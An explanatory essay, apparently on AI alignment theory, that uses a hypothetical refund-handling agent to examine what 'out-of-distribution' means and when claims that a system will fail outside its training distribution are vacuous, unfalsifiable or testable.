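# Out-of-distribution environments and when a claim of failure in them has content

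## Training distributions, environments and claims about failure elsewhere

Machine-learning researchers call a situation *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for an AI system when it differs in a stated way from the situations in a reference distribution, usually the one the system's training data came from. The term appears most often in warnings that a system that behaves well in training will fail out of distribution. Depending on which situations the speaker has in mind, such a warning can be precise and alarming, plainly false, or so vague that it would apply to any possible AI system.

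Warnings about failure outside the training distribution matter especially to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Developers who see a system misbehave in training can retrain it or decline to release it. They would like similar assurance about situations they have not tested, but they cannot test some of these, either because nobody has foreseen them or because the test itself could do the damage, as it could if an agent were given control of a real power grid. People in the field disagree about whether an argument about future situations that nobody can yet describe means anything.

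### A refund agent and its training distribution

Suppose an online retailer whose customers all write in English trains a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The agent is a language model that can call software tools as well as write messages. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the store's rules allow a refund, and then either issues the refund or explains why not.

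Researchers test agents much like this. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a mock shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, wrote a store policy for it, and had a second language model play the customers. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) still uses this set-up, running 114 of the shop's tasks with GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agents. The rules resemble those of a real shop. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes a later version of the benchmark in which the agent must get an explicit yes from the customer before cancelling an order, and refunds reach gift cards immediately but take five to seven business days for other payment methods. The one difference is that the imaginary refund agent learned the store's rules during training and does not read them with each request.

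Suppose 40% of its training requests concern clothes that do not fit, 25% concern late parcels, and 1% concern orders paid for with a gift card. A *distribution* over situations assigns probabilities like these across every situation that could come up. Its *support* is the set of situations with positive probability. (Where situations vary continuously, each single one may have probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a point is in the support if every open region around it has positive probability.) The gift-card request is rare but inside the support, while a request in Portuguese is outside it, at least if the reference distribution is the retailer's own training data. The underlying language model's earlier general training probably included plenty of Portuguese, which is one reason there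 are competing definitions of OOD.

### What the same-distribution assumption buys

Most of what theory can guarantee about a trained system rests on one assumption, that the cases it meets later come from the same distribution as the cases it learned from. The classic version is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out, a learning algorithm receives examples $x$ that come independently from an unknown distribution $D$, each with its correct label $f(x)$, and produces a rule $h$. The algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

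$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky, unrepresentative sample, and the $\varepsilon$ allows for rare cases that no reasonable sample would contain. The result is strong because $D$ can be any distribution, provided that the correct rule $f$ comes from a class simple enough to learn. But the formula measures error on the same $D$ that supplied the examples, so the result doesn't cover any other distribution. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. In *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, Bartlett and Williamson named this use of a single distribution the distribution-invariance assumption. They considered it unrealistic and worked out bounds on how many examples a learner needs when the two distributions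 differ.

In practice developers rely less on such theorems than on a test set, a batch of fresh cases they keep out of training. Test sets depend on the same assumption. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that measuring the error rate to within one percentage point of the true one with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 cases by the usual normal approximation, or about 15,000 by a more conservative inequality that holds for finite samples. So a retailer with 15,000 fresh refund requests can know quite well the agent's error rate on requests that arrive in the training proportions.

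The test result is also an average, so it can hide a kind of request that the agent always gets wrong. Suppose gift-card orders make up 1% of requests, and the agent gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 1%. After Christmas, people return unwanted presents, and gift-card orders rise to 30% of requests. The error rate is now 30%, although the agent has not changed and every kind of request occurred in training.

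The retailer could have predicted the later error rate by reweighting its test cases. If $q(x)$ is the probability of a request in training and $p(x)$ is its probability later, each test case gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Gift-card cases get a weight of 30, and the estimated error rate is 30%, which is correct. This method requires a rough estimate of the later proportions, and the correct answer to each request must stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that every later case must also have had some chance of occurring in training. For the Portuguese request, $q(x)$ is zero, so the weight is infinite. Reweighting English test cases, however many there are, can't give an estimate of the agent's error rate in Portuguese without an assumption about how its error rates in the two languages are related.

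### When the inputs change and when the right answers change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it meets later. One kind is a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, as in the Christmas surge in gift-card requests. Another is a *concept shift*, in which the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 on 1 January. A request that arrives 20 days after delivery may match a training request word for word, but the agent should now refuse it. An agent that still approves it would be making a mistake that test cases from December wouldn't reveal, because it would score perfectly on them.

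Concept shift can make any learner fail. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell that the labels have changed. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise insist in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers must restrict the types and degrees of shift they consider, since no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution.

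Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends partly on what counts as the input. The agents in τ-bench receive the store policy as text along with the conversation, so for them the January change to the return window would be a covariate shift. The policy text would be new, but the right answer to each combination of policy and request would stay the same. The refund agent doesn't receive the policy, so for it the same change is a concept shift. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), input shifts are more common in computer vision, where people label the same picture consistently, while changes in the relation between input and answer are more common in tabular data, because the tables leave out variables that matter. The refund agent's input leaves out the return window in the same way.

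The distinction is even harder to draw outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift gives no determinate value there, so it cannot settle whether the right answer to the Portuguese request has changed since training. The definition compares the right answers under the old and new distributions, but the old distribution fixes answers only where it puts some probability. Elsewhere, any answer is consistent with it. The retailer may have a firm opinion about Portuguese requests, but the training distribution does not contain it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing new situations with training situations, mostly nearby ones, and comparing the right answers across each pair. This produces a definite number, but the number depends on the chosen measure of distance, so somebody still has to decide which English request a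 given Portuguese one resembles.

### What an environment adds

So far we have assumed that requests arrive one at a time, each independent of the last. That assumption suits a system that labels pictures, but not an agent, whose actions affect what it sees next.

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$ with probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. The function $p$ describes how the environment works. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even if the agent knows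 all about it. For the refund agent, the environment therefore includes the customers, the order database, the payment tools and the return policy, which the agent may know in full but cannot rewrite.

An environment is everything outside the system that determines what inputs it gets and what its actions lead to. In τ-bench, the environment includes a database, which is an ordinary program that responds to the same command in the same way every time, and a simulated customer, whose replies vary from run to run. The agent sees only part of this environment, since it cannot inspect the database directly and learns only what its tools return. ICLR Blogposts' *Key Definitions* (2026) gives the similar example of an agent that operates a computer and may see only screenshots.

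An agent can therefore leave its training distribution while the outside world stays the same. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses systems that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the refund agent learned from transcripts of an experienced clerk, and picks the wrong step 1% of the time in the situations the clerk gets into. Over a conversation of 20 steps, that rate would give 0.2 expected mistakes. But the 1% holds only for the clerk's situations. Once the agent has opened the wrong order, it is in a conversation the clerk never had, and it may err at every step. With error rate $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as large as $T^2\varepsilon$, which here is 4 instead of 0.2. This is a worst case, though the paper cites problems in which the growth is quadratic.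 Its remedy is to let the agent act, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, and train on those as well. The expected number of mistakes beyond the expert's own then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps.

The environment can also respond to the agent over a longer period. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender whose model predicts repayment partly from whether applicants wear Oxford shoes, because those who do tend to repay. Once the lender starts granting loans on that basis, applicants catch on, and soon they all wear Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Similarly, customers who discovered that a certain sad story always gets a refund from the refund agent would start telling it. A test set of last year's messages would not include this change, because nobody had a reason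 to tell the story then.

### "It will behave badly out of distribution"

Suppose someone claims that the refund agent will behave badly out of distribution. Checking this claim requires knowing which environments they mean, how much those environments differ from training, and what would count as bad behavior.

The environments discussed so far include the shop after Christmas, the shop with the 14-day return window, a shop with Portuguese customers, and a shop whose customers have learned to manipulate the agent. Another would be the same agent connected to a bank's payment system. All of these differ from the training distribution, and there is no reason to expect the agent to do equally well or badly in all of them. It might handle Portuguese without trouble but keep applying the old return window for months.

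Naming the kind of environment doesn't specify how much it differs from the training distribution. Gift-card orders can rise from 1% of requests to 2% or to 60%. Customers can use an occasional Portuguese word in an English message or write entirely in Portuguese. An agent that works at one end of such a range may fail at the other. Saying that an agent fails "when customers write in Portuguese" is therefore better than saying it fails "out of distribution", but whether the claim is true can still depend on how much Portuguese they use.

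People can disagree about what counts as bad even in a mock shop with written rules. Yao and colleagues count a conversation as a success if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer the necessary facts. They concede that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for instance by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. *DRIP-R* (2026) studies harder cases, in which the store's return policy is ambiguous and allows more than one outcome. Agents with a "very helpful" persona refused such requests less often than agents with a "direct" one. The effect was modest but appeared in all four models, and what replaced the refusals (a full refund, a partial one, or handing the case on) varied with the model. A shop owner concerned with margins and one concerned with keeping customers could disagree about whether an agent that gave a generous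 refund had failed.

The bare claim that an agent will fail outside its training distribution doesn't specify the environment or what counts as failure. Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese, and the agent answers in stiff English and pays a refund that the policy neither requires nor forbids. The person who made the claim may say it has come true, while someone else may say the agent did rather well, and the claim gives them no way to settle the disagreement. If the agent had answered in flawless Portuguese and paid exactly what was due, the first person could still have said that it would fail in some other environment.

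## When a claim that a system will fail is empty

Every agent fails in some environment, and the proof takes a few lines. The claim that the refund agent would fail in some other environment is therefore true. But the claim is equally true of the best possible agent and a dreadful one, so a retailer learns nothing about the refund agent from it.

### Vacuous, unfalsifiable and untestable for now

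A claim about a system is *vacuous* if it is true of every possible system and so doesn't distinguish one system from another. It is *unfalsifiable* if no possible observation could contradict it. It is *untestable for now* if some observation could contradict it, but nobody can yet make that observation safely, or at all. A claim can have one of these properties without having the others.

The claim that the refund agent will never send a message faster than light is vacuous, because it is true of every agent that anyone could build. But we can easily describe an observation that would contradict it, such as a message that arrived before light could have covered the distance.

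The claim that some message, of whatever length, would get the agent to order a refund of more than $500 has content, because it is false of an agent with a line of ordinary code that deletes any such order. But a tester who can only write to the agent and read its replies cannot refute the claim, since even after a million harmless replies the next message might still work. The claim is unfalsifiable for this tester, although a programmer who can read the agent's code could quickly refute it by finding that line. Anyone who calls a claim unfalsifiable should therefore say which observations they have in mind.

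Finally, suppose someone predicts that the agent, once connected to a real bank's payment system, will approve more than one forged request in a hundred during its first week. A week of records would show whether this is true, but no sensible bank would run the experiment, so the prediction is untestable for now. It still distinguishes careful agents from careless ones, and it may become testable if somebody builds a good enough imitation of the bank.

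### An environment that penalises whatever the agent does

An *existential claim* has the form "there is an environment in which the system fails". The bare form doesn't limit which environments count or what failing means. To show that it is vacuous, we can take any system and its *policy* $\pi$, the rule that gives its action for every possible history of what it has seen and done. A system that keeps learning also has a fixed policy, because its learning is part of how it gets from a history to an action.

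Let $\mu$ be the training environment, let training end at step $T$, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Now define a new environment $\nu$ by the reward it pays for action $a$ after history $h$ at step $t$:

$$\nu(h,a)=\begin{cases}\mu(h,a) & \text{if } t<T\\ 0 & \text{if } t\geq T \text{ and } a=\pi(h)\\ 1 & \text{if } t\geq T \text{ and } a\neq\pi(h)\end{cases}$$

Until step $T$, $\nu$ behaves exactly like the training environment. After that, the system earns 0 at every step, though any other action would earn 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the same construction, without the training period, to show that no agent a computer can run will eventually do well in every environment a computer can simulate. The paper treats the construction as a standard trick.

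For the refund agent, $\nu$ could be a shop that behaves as it did in training until the end of December. From 1 January, the shop runs a copy of the agent on each request and its rules require the opposite of what the copy decides, so the agent gets every request wrong. Defining failure by results, such as a customer losing money, doesn't rule out such environments, because the environment also determines the results of the agent's actions. The shop could use the copy's decision to set up the payment system so that the agent's command makes the customer lose money.

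If the agent chooses at random, the environment penalises whichever action the agent is most likely to take. With two actions, the agent can then expect at most half the available reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) mentions that a simple modification likewise extends one of Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility results to agents that randomise.

An agent can fail even in an environment that isn't openly hostile. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, there are two buttons, *up* and *down*. At first *up* always gives a reward of ½ and *down* gives 0, so an agent that learns well settles on *up* and tries *down* only occasionally. From some point on, a long enough unbroken run of *down* would make every later press of *down* give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it gets the same rewards as before and has no sign that anything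 has changed. The value of its future rewards is at most ½, while another policy would get at least ¾.

Every other system also has an environment that penalises it. An agent that always did the opposite of the refund agent would do perfectly in the shop described above, but another shop would penalise that agent. The same is true of a human clerk, because whatever the clerk would do with each request, there is a possible shop whose rules require something else, even if nobody could predict the clerk well enough to build it.

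Even theoretical ideals fail in some environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI, a mathematical model of a Bayesian agent with unlimited computation, would in the long run do as well as possible on average in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could reproduce. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau proved this false, because AIXI eventually stops exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes an agent called Inq that succeeds in the long run in every computable environment, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. But no computer could run Inq, and an environment that consulted Inq at every step would not be computable either, so Inq's guarantee does not cover it. The bare claim of failure isn't limited to computable environments, so it is true even of Inq.

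In some environments, every agent fails. Lattimore and Hutter mention "hell" states, which are extremely bad and impossible to leave. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for agents of this kind, points out that once an agent falls into such a trap, every policy counts as optimal because none does better than any other. The equivalent in the shop would be a payment system that breaks down permanently on 1 January, so that no refund reaches anybody. The refund agent's failure there would not be evidence against it, because refunds would fail whoever approved them.

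Bayes' rule makes the emptiness of the bare claim exact. On learning some fact $E$, one multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by the *likelihood ratio*

$$\frac{\Pr(E\mid\text{bad agent})}{\Pr(E\mid\text{good agent})}.$$

If $E$ is the fact that there is an environment in which the agent fails, $E$ has probability 1 whether the agent is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A retailer who thought that one agent in ten was bad should keep that estimate. A more specific claim can change it. Suppose that 80% of bad agents, but only 20% of good ones, mishandle more than one Portuguese request in twenty. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so learning that this agent does so raises the odds that it is bad from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to about 31%.

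Counting all conceivable environments doesn't even show that bad agents fail in more of them than good ones do. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before it appears. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Hilary Putnam had shown long before that for any learning machine there is a regularity it cannot learn, and that some other machine can learn this regularity along with everything the first can. Belot compares how many sequences a learner succeeds and fails on. After any given opening, exactly one continuation agrees with all the learner's later guesses. Finite openings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the learner succeeds on only a countable infinity of sequences. It fails on an uncountable infinity, which is larger. This is true of both the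 cleverest learner and one that always guesses 0.

### Five kinds of request, three of them in training

The best-known results of this sort are the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which are about average performance on inputs that a learner has not seen. A very small case shows the main idea.

Suppose the refund agent will only meet five kinds of request, and the shop's rules either grant or refuse each kind. Training included the right answers for three: clothes that don't fit (grant), late parcels (grant) and used goods (refuse). The agent has to guess the other two, and it guesses that the shop grants gift-card orders and refuses Portuguese requests. The right answers for those two could be any of four combinations.

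| Right answer for gift-card orders | Right answer for Portuguese requests | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Refuse | 0 |
| Grant | Grant | 1 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 1 |
| Refuse | Grant | 2 |

The agent makes four errors over the four possibilities, an average of one error on the two requests. Any other pair of guesses gives the same four error counts in a different order, so there is always one possibility in which the agent is wrong on both requests. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same arithmetic for someone who has tasted six of eight kinds of oatmeal and wants to predict the other two.

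Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general theorem. It concerns *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that did not occur in the training data. If each answer is simply right or wrong, then for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible truths that favour one as favour the other. With two possible answers to each input, and with $U$ giving every possible truth $f$ the same weight, every algorithm $A$ satisfies

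$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[\text{off-training-set error of }A\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The usual way to choose between algorithms is cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and picking the algorithm that does best on it. On this average, therefore, picking the algorithm that does *worst* on that data works equally well.

The theorem depends on how one scores errors. Wolpert noted that some algorithms have an advantage under squared error. If the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a learner that guesses ½ has an average squared error of ¼, while one that guesses 0 or 1 averages ½. Under a standard that penalises confident mistakes heavily, a cautious agent can therefore do better than a bold one even on Wolpert's average.

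The average also depends on giving every possible truth the same weight. Under this weighting, the agent in the example can't infer anything about the other two answers from the three it knows. This excludes even plausible inferences, such as that a shop that grants refunds for clothes that don't fit will also grant them when the customer writes in Portuguese. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called this a universe "in which learning is impossible".

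Wolpert replies that a non-uniform weighting might equally favour the wrong algorithm, and that averaging over all possible weightings gives the same tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average needs a justification too, and that Wolpert has not given one. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and doesn't recommend believing in it. He still holds that anyone who prefers an algorithm needs some argument that the world suits it. He had called this an assumption about the physical universe in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*.

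Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that the theorem gives no reason to expect the refund agent to get half of all unfamiliar requests wrong. That conclusion would follow only if one believed in the uniform weighting, and it would then apply to every other agent and every human clerk. But Wolpert's demand for an assumption is reasonable, and someone who predicts that the agent will do badly on Portuguese requests must meet it too, with a view about how those requests relate to the ones in training.

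Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the part of the result that doesn't depend on an average. For any algorithm that goes from data to conclusions without further input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. They cite a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which its expected error is above ¼ while another learner makes no errors. The training and test cases come from the same distribution, so the claim that a learner fails on some distribution is true of every learner, even without distribution shift.

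One solution is to state the assumptions a learning method makes. Many standard algorithms take both data and a *model*, meaning a set of candidate rules, and can be proved to do about as well as the best rule in that set. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes that every learning method works in some circumstances and fails in others, and extends Putnam's argument to a famous attempt at a universal method of prediction. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes artificial cases. A claim that a system will fail needs the same kind of restriction, because otherwise the artificial cases make it true automatically.

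Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same mistake in some arguments that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of that view, on the minds that a trillion bits can specify. Yudkowsky pointed out that the claim that at least one of these minds has a certain property has roughly two-to-the-trillionth chances to be true. This is a good reason to believe that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to build one, since they don't pick minds at random from that space. Gyges acknowledges that some defenders say they only ever meant to establish possibility, but considers this a retreat from what they usually claim. Either way, concluding that a bad outcome is likely requires knowing how probable each possibility is, which can't be learned from the number of bad ones.

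### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the problem of the unseen answers in a different form. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that he invented the word *grue* for anything that is either green and observed before now, or blue and not observed before now. Suppose someone has examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. The emeralds are all grue too, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that the next emerald will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

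Test results for the refund agent have the same problem. Every correct decision before 1 January fits both "the agent handles requests correctly" and "the agent handles requests correctly until 1 January and wrongly afterwards", so more tests in December cannot show which generalisation is true.

The record of a clerk with thirty years of good decisions fits the same two generalisations, and so does a calculator's, so this fit is no reason to distrust the agent in particular. Expecting the agent to go wrong in January requires a more specific reason, for instance that the return window changes then and the agent doesn't receive the new policy.

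Researchers often trace the no-free-lunch theorems to David Hume, who argued that past regularities cannot by themselves justify expectations about the future. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle instead. The small example fits this reading well. Its three training answers match four different patterns, so even a learner who knows that patterns will continue has to decide which one will.

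### Why a failed search does not refute an existential claim

The speaker could instead claim only that somewhere, at some time, a real shop will run the agent and the agent will approve a forged request there. Inventing a shop can't prove this, because the retailer might scrap the agent before it meets a forger. The claim is therefore not vacuous, but it is unfalsifiable. As the philosopher Karl Popper argued, observations can't rule out such a claim because no one can search every place and time.

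Popper called statements such as "there are white ravens" *strictly existential*. They assert that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, with no limit on where or when. One white raven would verify the statement, but no observation could falsify it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future included. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, failing to see a unicorn in a particular place doesn't show that there are none anywhere else.

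The opposite statement, that no raven is white, is universal, so a single white raven can refute it but no search can verify it. Similarly, a developer who says the agent will never approve a forged request risks being proved wrong, while a critic who says it someday will does not. The first forged request the agent approves proves the developer wrong and the critic right, but however long the agent goes without approving one, the critic can still say it will happen later.

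Popper classed strictly existential statements as metaphysical rather than scientific, but he didn't think they were meaningless, and he allowed that they could contribute to a testable theory. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic table implied that such an element existed, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr worked out several of its properties from his theory. A critic of the refund agent could likewise make the claim that it will fail part of a testable theory. Suppose the critic thinks the agent recognises forgeries mainly by certain English phrases. This theory implies that forged requests in Portuguese should succeed much more often than forged requests in English, and a few hundred test messages could show that they don't.

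### Five forms of claim

How a speaker limits the environments determines what evidence can bear on the claim.

| Form of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some environment | There is an environment in which the agent fails. | The penalising construction, which already confirms it for every agent | Nothing |
| Some environment in a stated class | At least one Portuguese request of under 200 words gets a refund that the shop's rules forbid. | One such request | A check of every request in the class, or a proof that covers them all |
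| A stated share of a weighted class | The agent mishandles at least 5% of Portuguese requests, weighted by how often customers send them. | A random sample with an error rate well above 5% | A large enough random sample with an error rate well below 5% |
| The worst case within a stated distance | Some change in the mix of requests that affects at most 10% of the total pushes the error rate above 8%. | One change of that size that does so | A calculation or proof that no change of that size does so |
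| The first environment that meets a description | In the first Brazilian shop to use the agent, more than 2% of its refunds in the first month will break the shop's rules. | That month's records, if the figure is above 2% | The same records, if the figure is 2% or less |

Naming a class makes it possible for an existential claim to be false, but the claim may still be very hard to refute. Nobody could try every Portuguese message of under 200 words, even though there are finitely many. A long search that finds no failure makes the claim less likely without ruling it out. Refuting it outright usually requires knowing how the agent works, as with the line of code that deletes large refund orders.

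Claims about the share of cases that fail are easier to test, because a sample can represent the class if it is drawn according to the stated weights. If the agent mishandled 5% of Portuguese requests, the probability of finding no mistakes in 100 randomly drawn requests would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, write down both the average and the worst case for a system that will meet new *domains*, which here could be different shops. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a distribution over shops and $L_p(f)$ the error rate of system $f$ in shop $p$. The average error rate is $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{E}}[L_p(f)]$, and the worst case is the highest error rate in any shop in the support of $\mathcal{E}$. They observe that one typically cannot get an unbiased estimate of the worst case. What they can bound is the error rate in *most* shops. If the average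 is $L$ and the variance between shops is $V$, then a shop drawn from $\mathcal{E}$ has, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, an error rate of at most

$$L+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,V}.$$

Suppose the average error rate is 2% and the standard deviation is one percentage point. Then at least 95% of shops, by weight, have an error rate below about 6.4%. The remaining 5% could include a shop where the agent gets everything wrong. Evidence can therefore refute a claim about the share of shops where the agent fails without refuting a claim about the worst shop.

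Limiting the distance makes some worst cases easy to calculate. Take again the agent that gets only gift-card requests wrong, when these make up 1% of all requests. If at most 10% of all requests can change from one kind to another, the worst change turns that 10% into gift-card requests and raises the error rate to 11%. The claim that some change of this size pushes the error rate above 8% is therefore true, and the same claim about 20% is false. The calculation assumes that the right answers stay the same and that the agent stays as accurate on each kind of request. Mathematicians have defined many such classes and distances, which differ in the changes they allow.

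The prediction about the first Brazilian shop concerns a single environment, which the speaker identifies without knowing what it will be like. It involves no search, average or worst case. The prediction can't be tested until such a shop opens. If none ever opens, it never turns out true or false in any useful sense, so a careful speaker would add a date.

### When somebody produces an ordinary environment

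One might object that the bare existential claim is less empty than this suggests. People who say that there is an environment in which an agent fails often give an example, which may not involve copies of the agent or malicious payment systems. The retailer would clearly learn something if a critic showed that the refund agent miscalculates the return window for customers in Thailand, where people commonly write the year in the Buddhist calendar, 543 years ahead of the Western one.

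But the retailer has learned that the agent fails *with Thai dates*. This is false of many other agents, and the retailer now knows what to fix. It follows that the agent fails in some environment, but that was true before anyone thought of Thailand and would still be true after the retailer fixed the dates.

Finding any failure in an ordinary environment may be evidence that such failures are common, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many environments the critic tried. Suppose a poor agent fails in 1 ordinary environment in 100 and a good one fails in 1 in 10,000. A critic who tries 300 environments at random will find at least one failure with a probability of about 95% for the poor agent and 3% for the good one, so finding a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favor of the agent being the poor one. If the critic tries a million environments, a failure is practically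 certain for either agent, and the ratio falls to about 1. A critic who shows a failure without saying how many environments they tried has left out most of the information needed to judge it.

The critic and the developer also have to define "ordinary" before the search begins. Buddhist calendar dates, for example, are ordinary in Bangkok but rare in Ohio. If the critic decides what is ordinary after seeing where the agent fails, nearly any failure will qualify, and the developer can exclude nearly any failure in the same way. Once they agree on a list of countries and a range of customers, the claim is that the agent fails in at least one environment within those limits, and a single such failure confirms it.

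A single failure can also matter, however rare it is, when someone will go looking for it. A fraudster doesn't send the refund agent a random sample of messages. If one wording in a million gets a forged refund approved, and the fraudster can easily try a million wordings, the retailer will lose money. The retailer should therefore care whether such a wording exists among the messages a fraudster could actually write and send. If the agent has a fixed limit on refunds, the retailer may be safe from losing more than that limit.

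## What makes an environment out-of-distribution

Someone who says that the refund agent will fail out of distribution means more than that it will fail somewhere. How much more depends on the definition of "out of distribution". The usual definition covers almost every real environment, and the obvious ways of narrowing it also have problems.

### Any difference at all

*OoD Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, that data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training and test data come from different distributions. Two distributions differ if even one event has a different probability under each. If gift-card orders make up 1% of requests in March and 1.1% in April, then April is OOD relative to March. A standard significance test would need about 163,000 requests from each month to detect this change four times out of five, and the change would hardly matter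 to the retailer. Any two months, shops or weekdays will differ at least this much in some respect, so almost any two real datasets satisfy the definition. Saying that an agent fails out of distribution in this sense might therefore mean only that it fails on a particular day of the week.

The definition also compares whole distributions, so it doesn't classify single requests. For example, a gift-card request that arrives in April could have arrived in March instead.

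Researchers who need a usable test therefore decide which differences count. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks for detecting OOD inputs, leaves the choice to the application but recommends comparing labels for most tasks. An image is then OOD if it shows something outside the categories the system learned. This works well for pictures of animals, but the refund agent's labels are "grant" and "refuse". Neither a Portuguese request nor a gift-card order would be OOD by this standard, because the right answer to each is still one of those two labels.

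OOD benchmarks usually take one dataset as the reference and unrelated datasets as the OOD cases. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that these datasets are arbitrarily different from the training data, and that the best methods already get nearly perfect results on them. OpenOOD separates "near" from "far" cases for this reason. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further and sort test images by how far they have shifted. They compare deciding which images are OOD to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

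### Four types of out-of-distribution data

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that researchers will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data instead, and the refund agent could meet all of them:

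- A *transformed distribution* results from changing the training cases in some stated way. The retailer could add typing errors to last year's requests, or run them through a translation program to turn them into Portuguese.
- A *related distribution* has a different source that shares some structure with the original one, such as next year's customers or another clothes shop's customers.
- A *complement distribution* consists of cases that the reference distribution leaves out. If every training message was a refund request, a customer who wants to cancel an insurance policy belongs here.
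- A *synthetic distribution* consists of cases that somebody constructs, such as a tester's invented order that arrived before the customer placed it.

"Portuguese requests" can belong to more than one of these types. Machine-translated requests form a transformed distribution, while messages from real Brazilian customers form a related one. The real messages may include complaints about customs duties that no translated message would contain, so an agent could do well on the translated requests and badly on the real ones.

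The retailer also wants the agent to handle these cases differently. The agent should answer a misspelt request as it would the correctly spelt one, but it should recognise that the insurance customer's message is outside its job and pass it to a person. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the other.

Experiments on text confirm that the type of shift matters. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares two ways of recognising OOD text on 14 pairs of English datasets, one using a classifier's confidence in its answer and the other using the probability a language model assigns to the text. The language-model method consistently did better when the background of the text had shifted, but worse when the meaning had. Both methods generally failed on datasets deliberately built to be difficult. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) likewise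 finds that OOD detectors for images reliably catch only the kinds of input their designers anticipated.

Farquhar and Gal also provide a template researchers can use to state the scope of the shift they considered. For the refund agent, researchers might name last year's requests as the reference distribution and the same requests machine-translated into Portuguese as the new one. They would add that the shop's rules stay the same and that the result doesn't cover requests customers write in Portuguese themselves.

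### Low probability density

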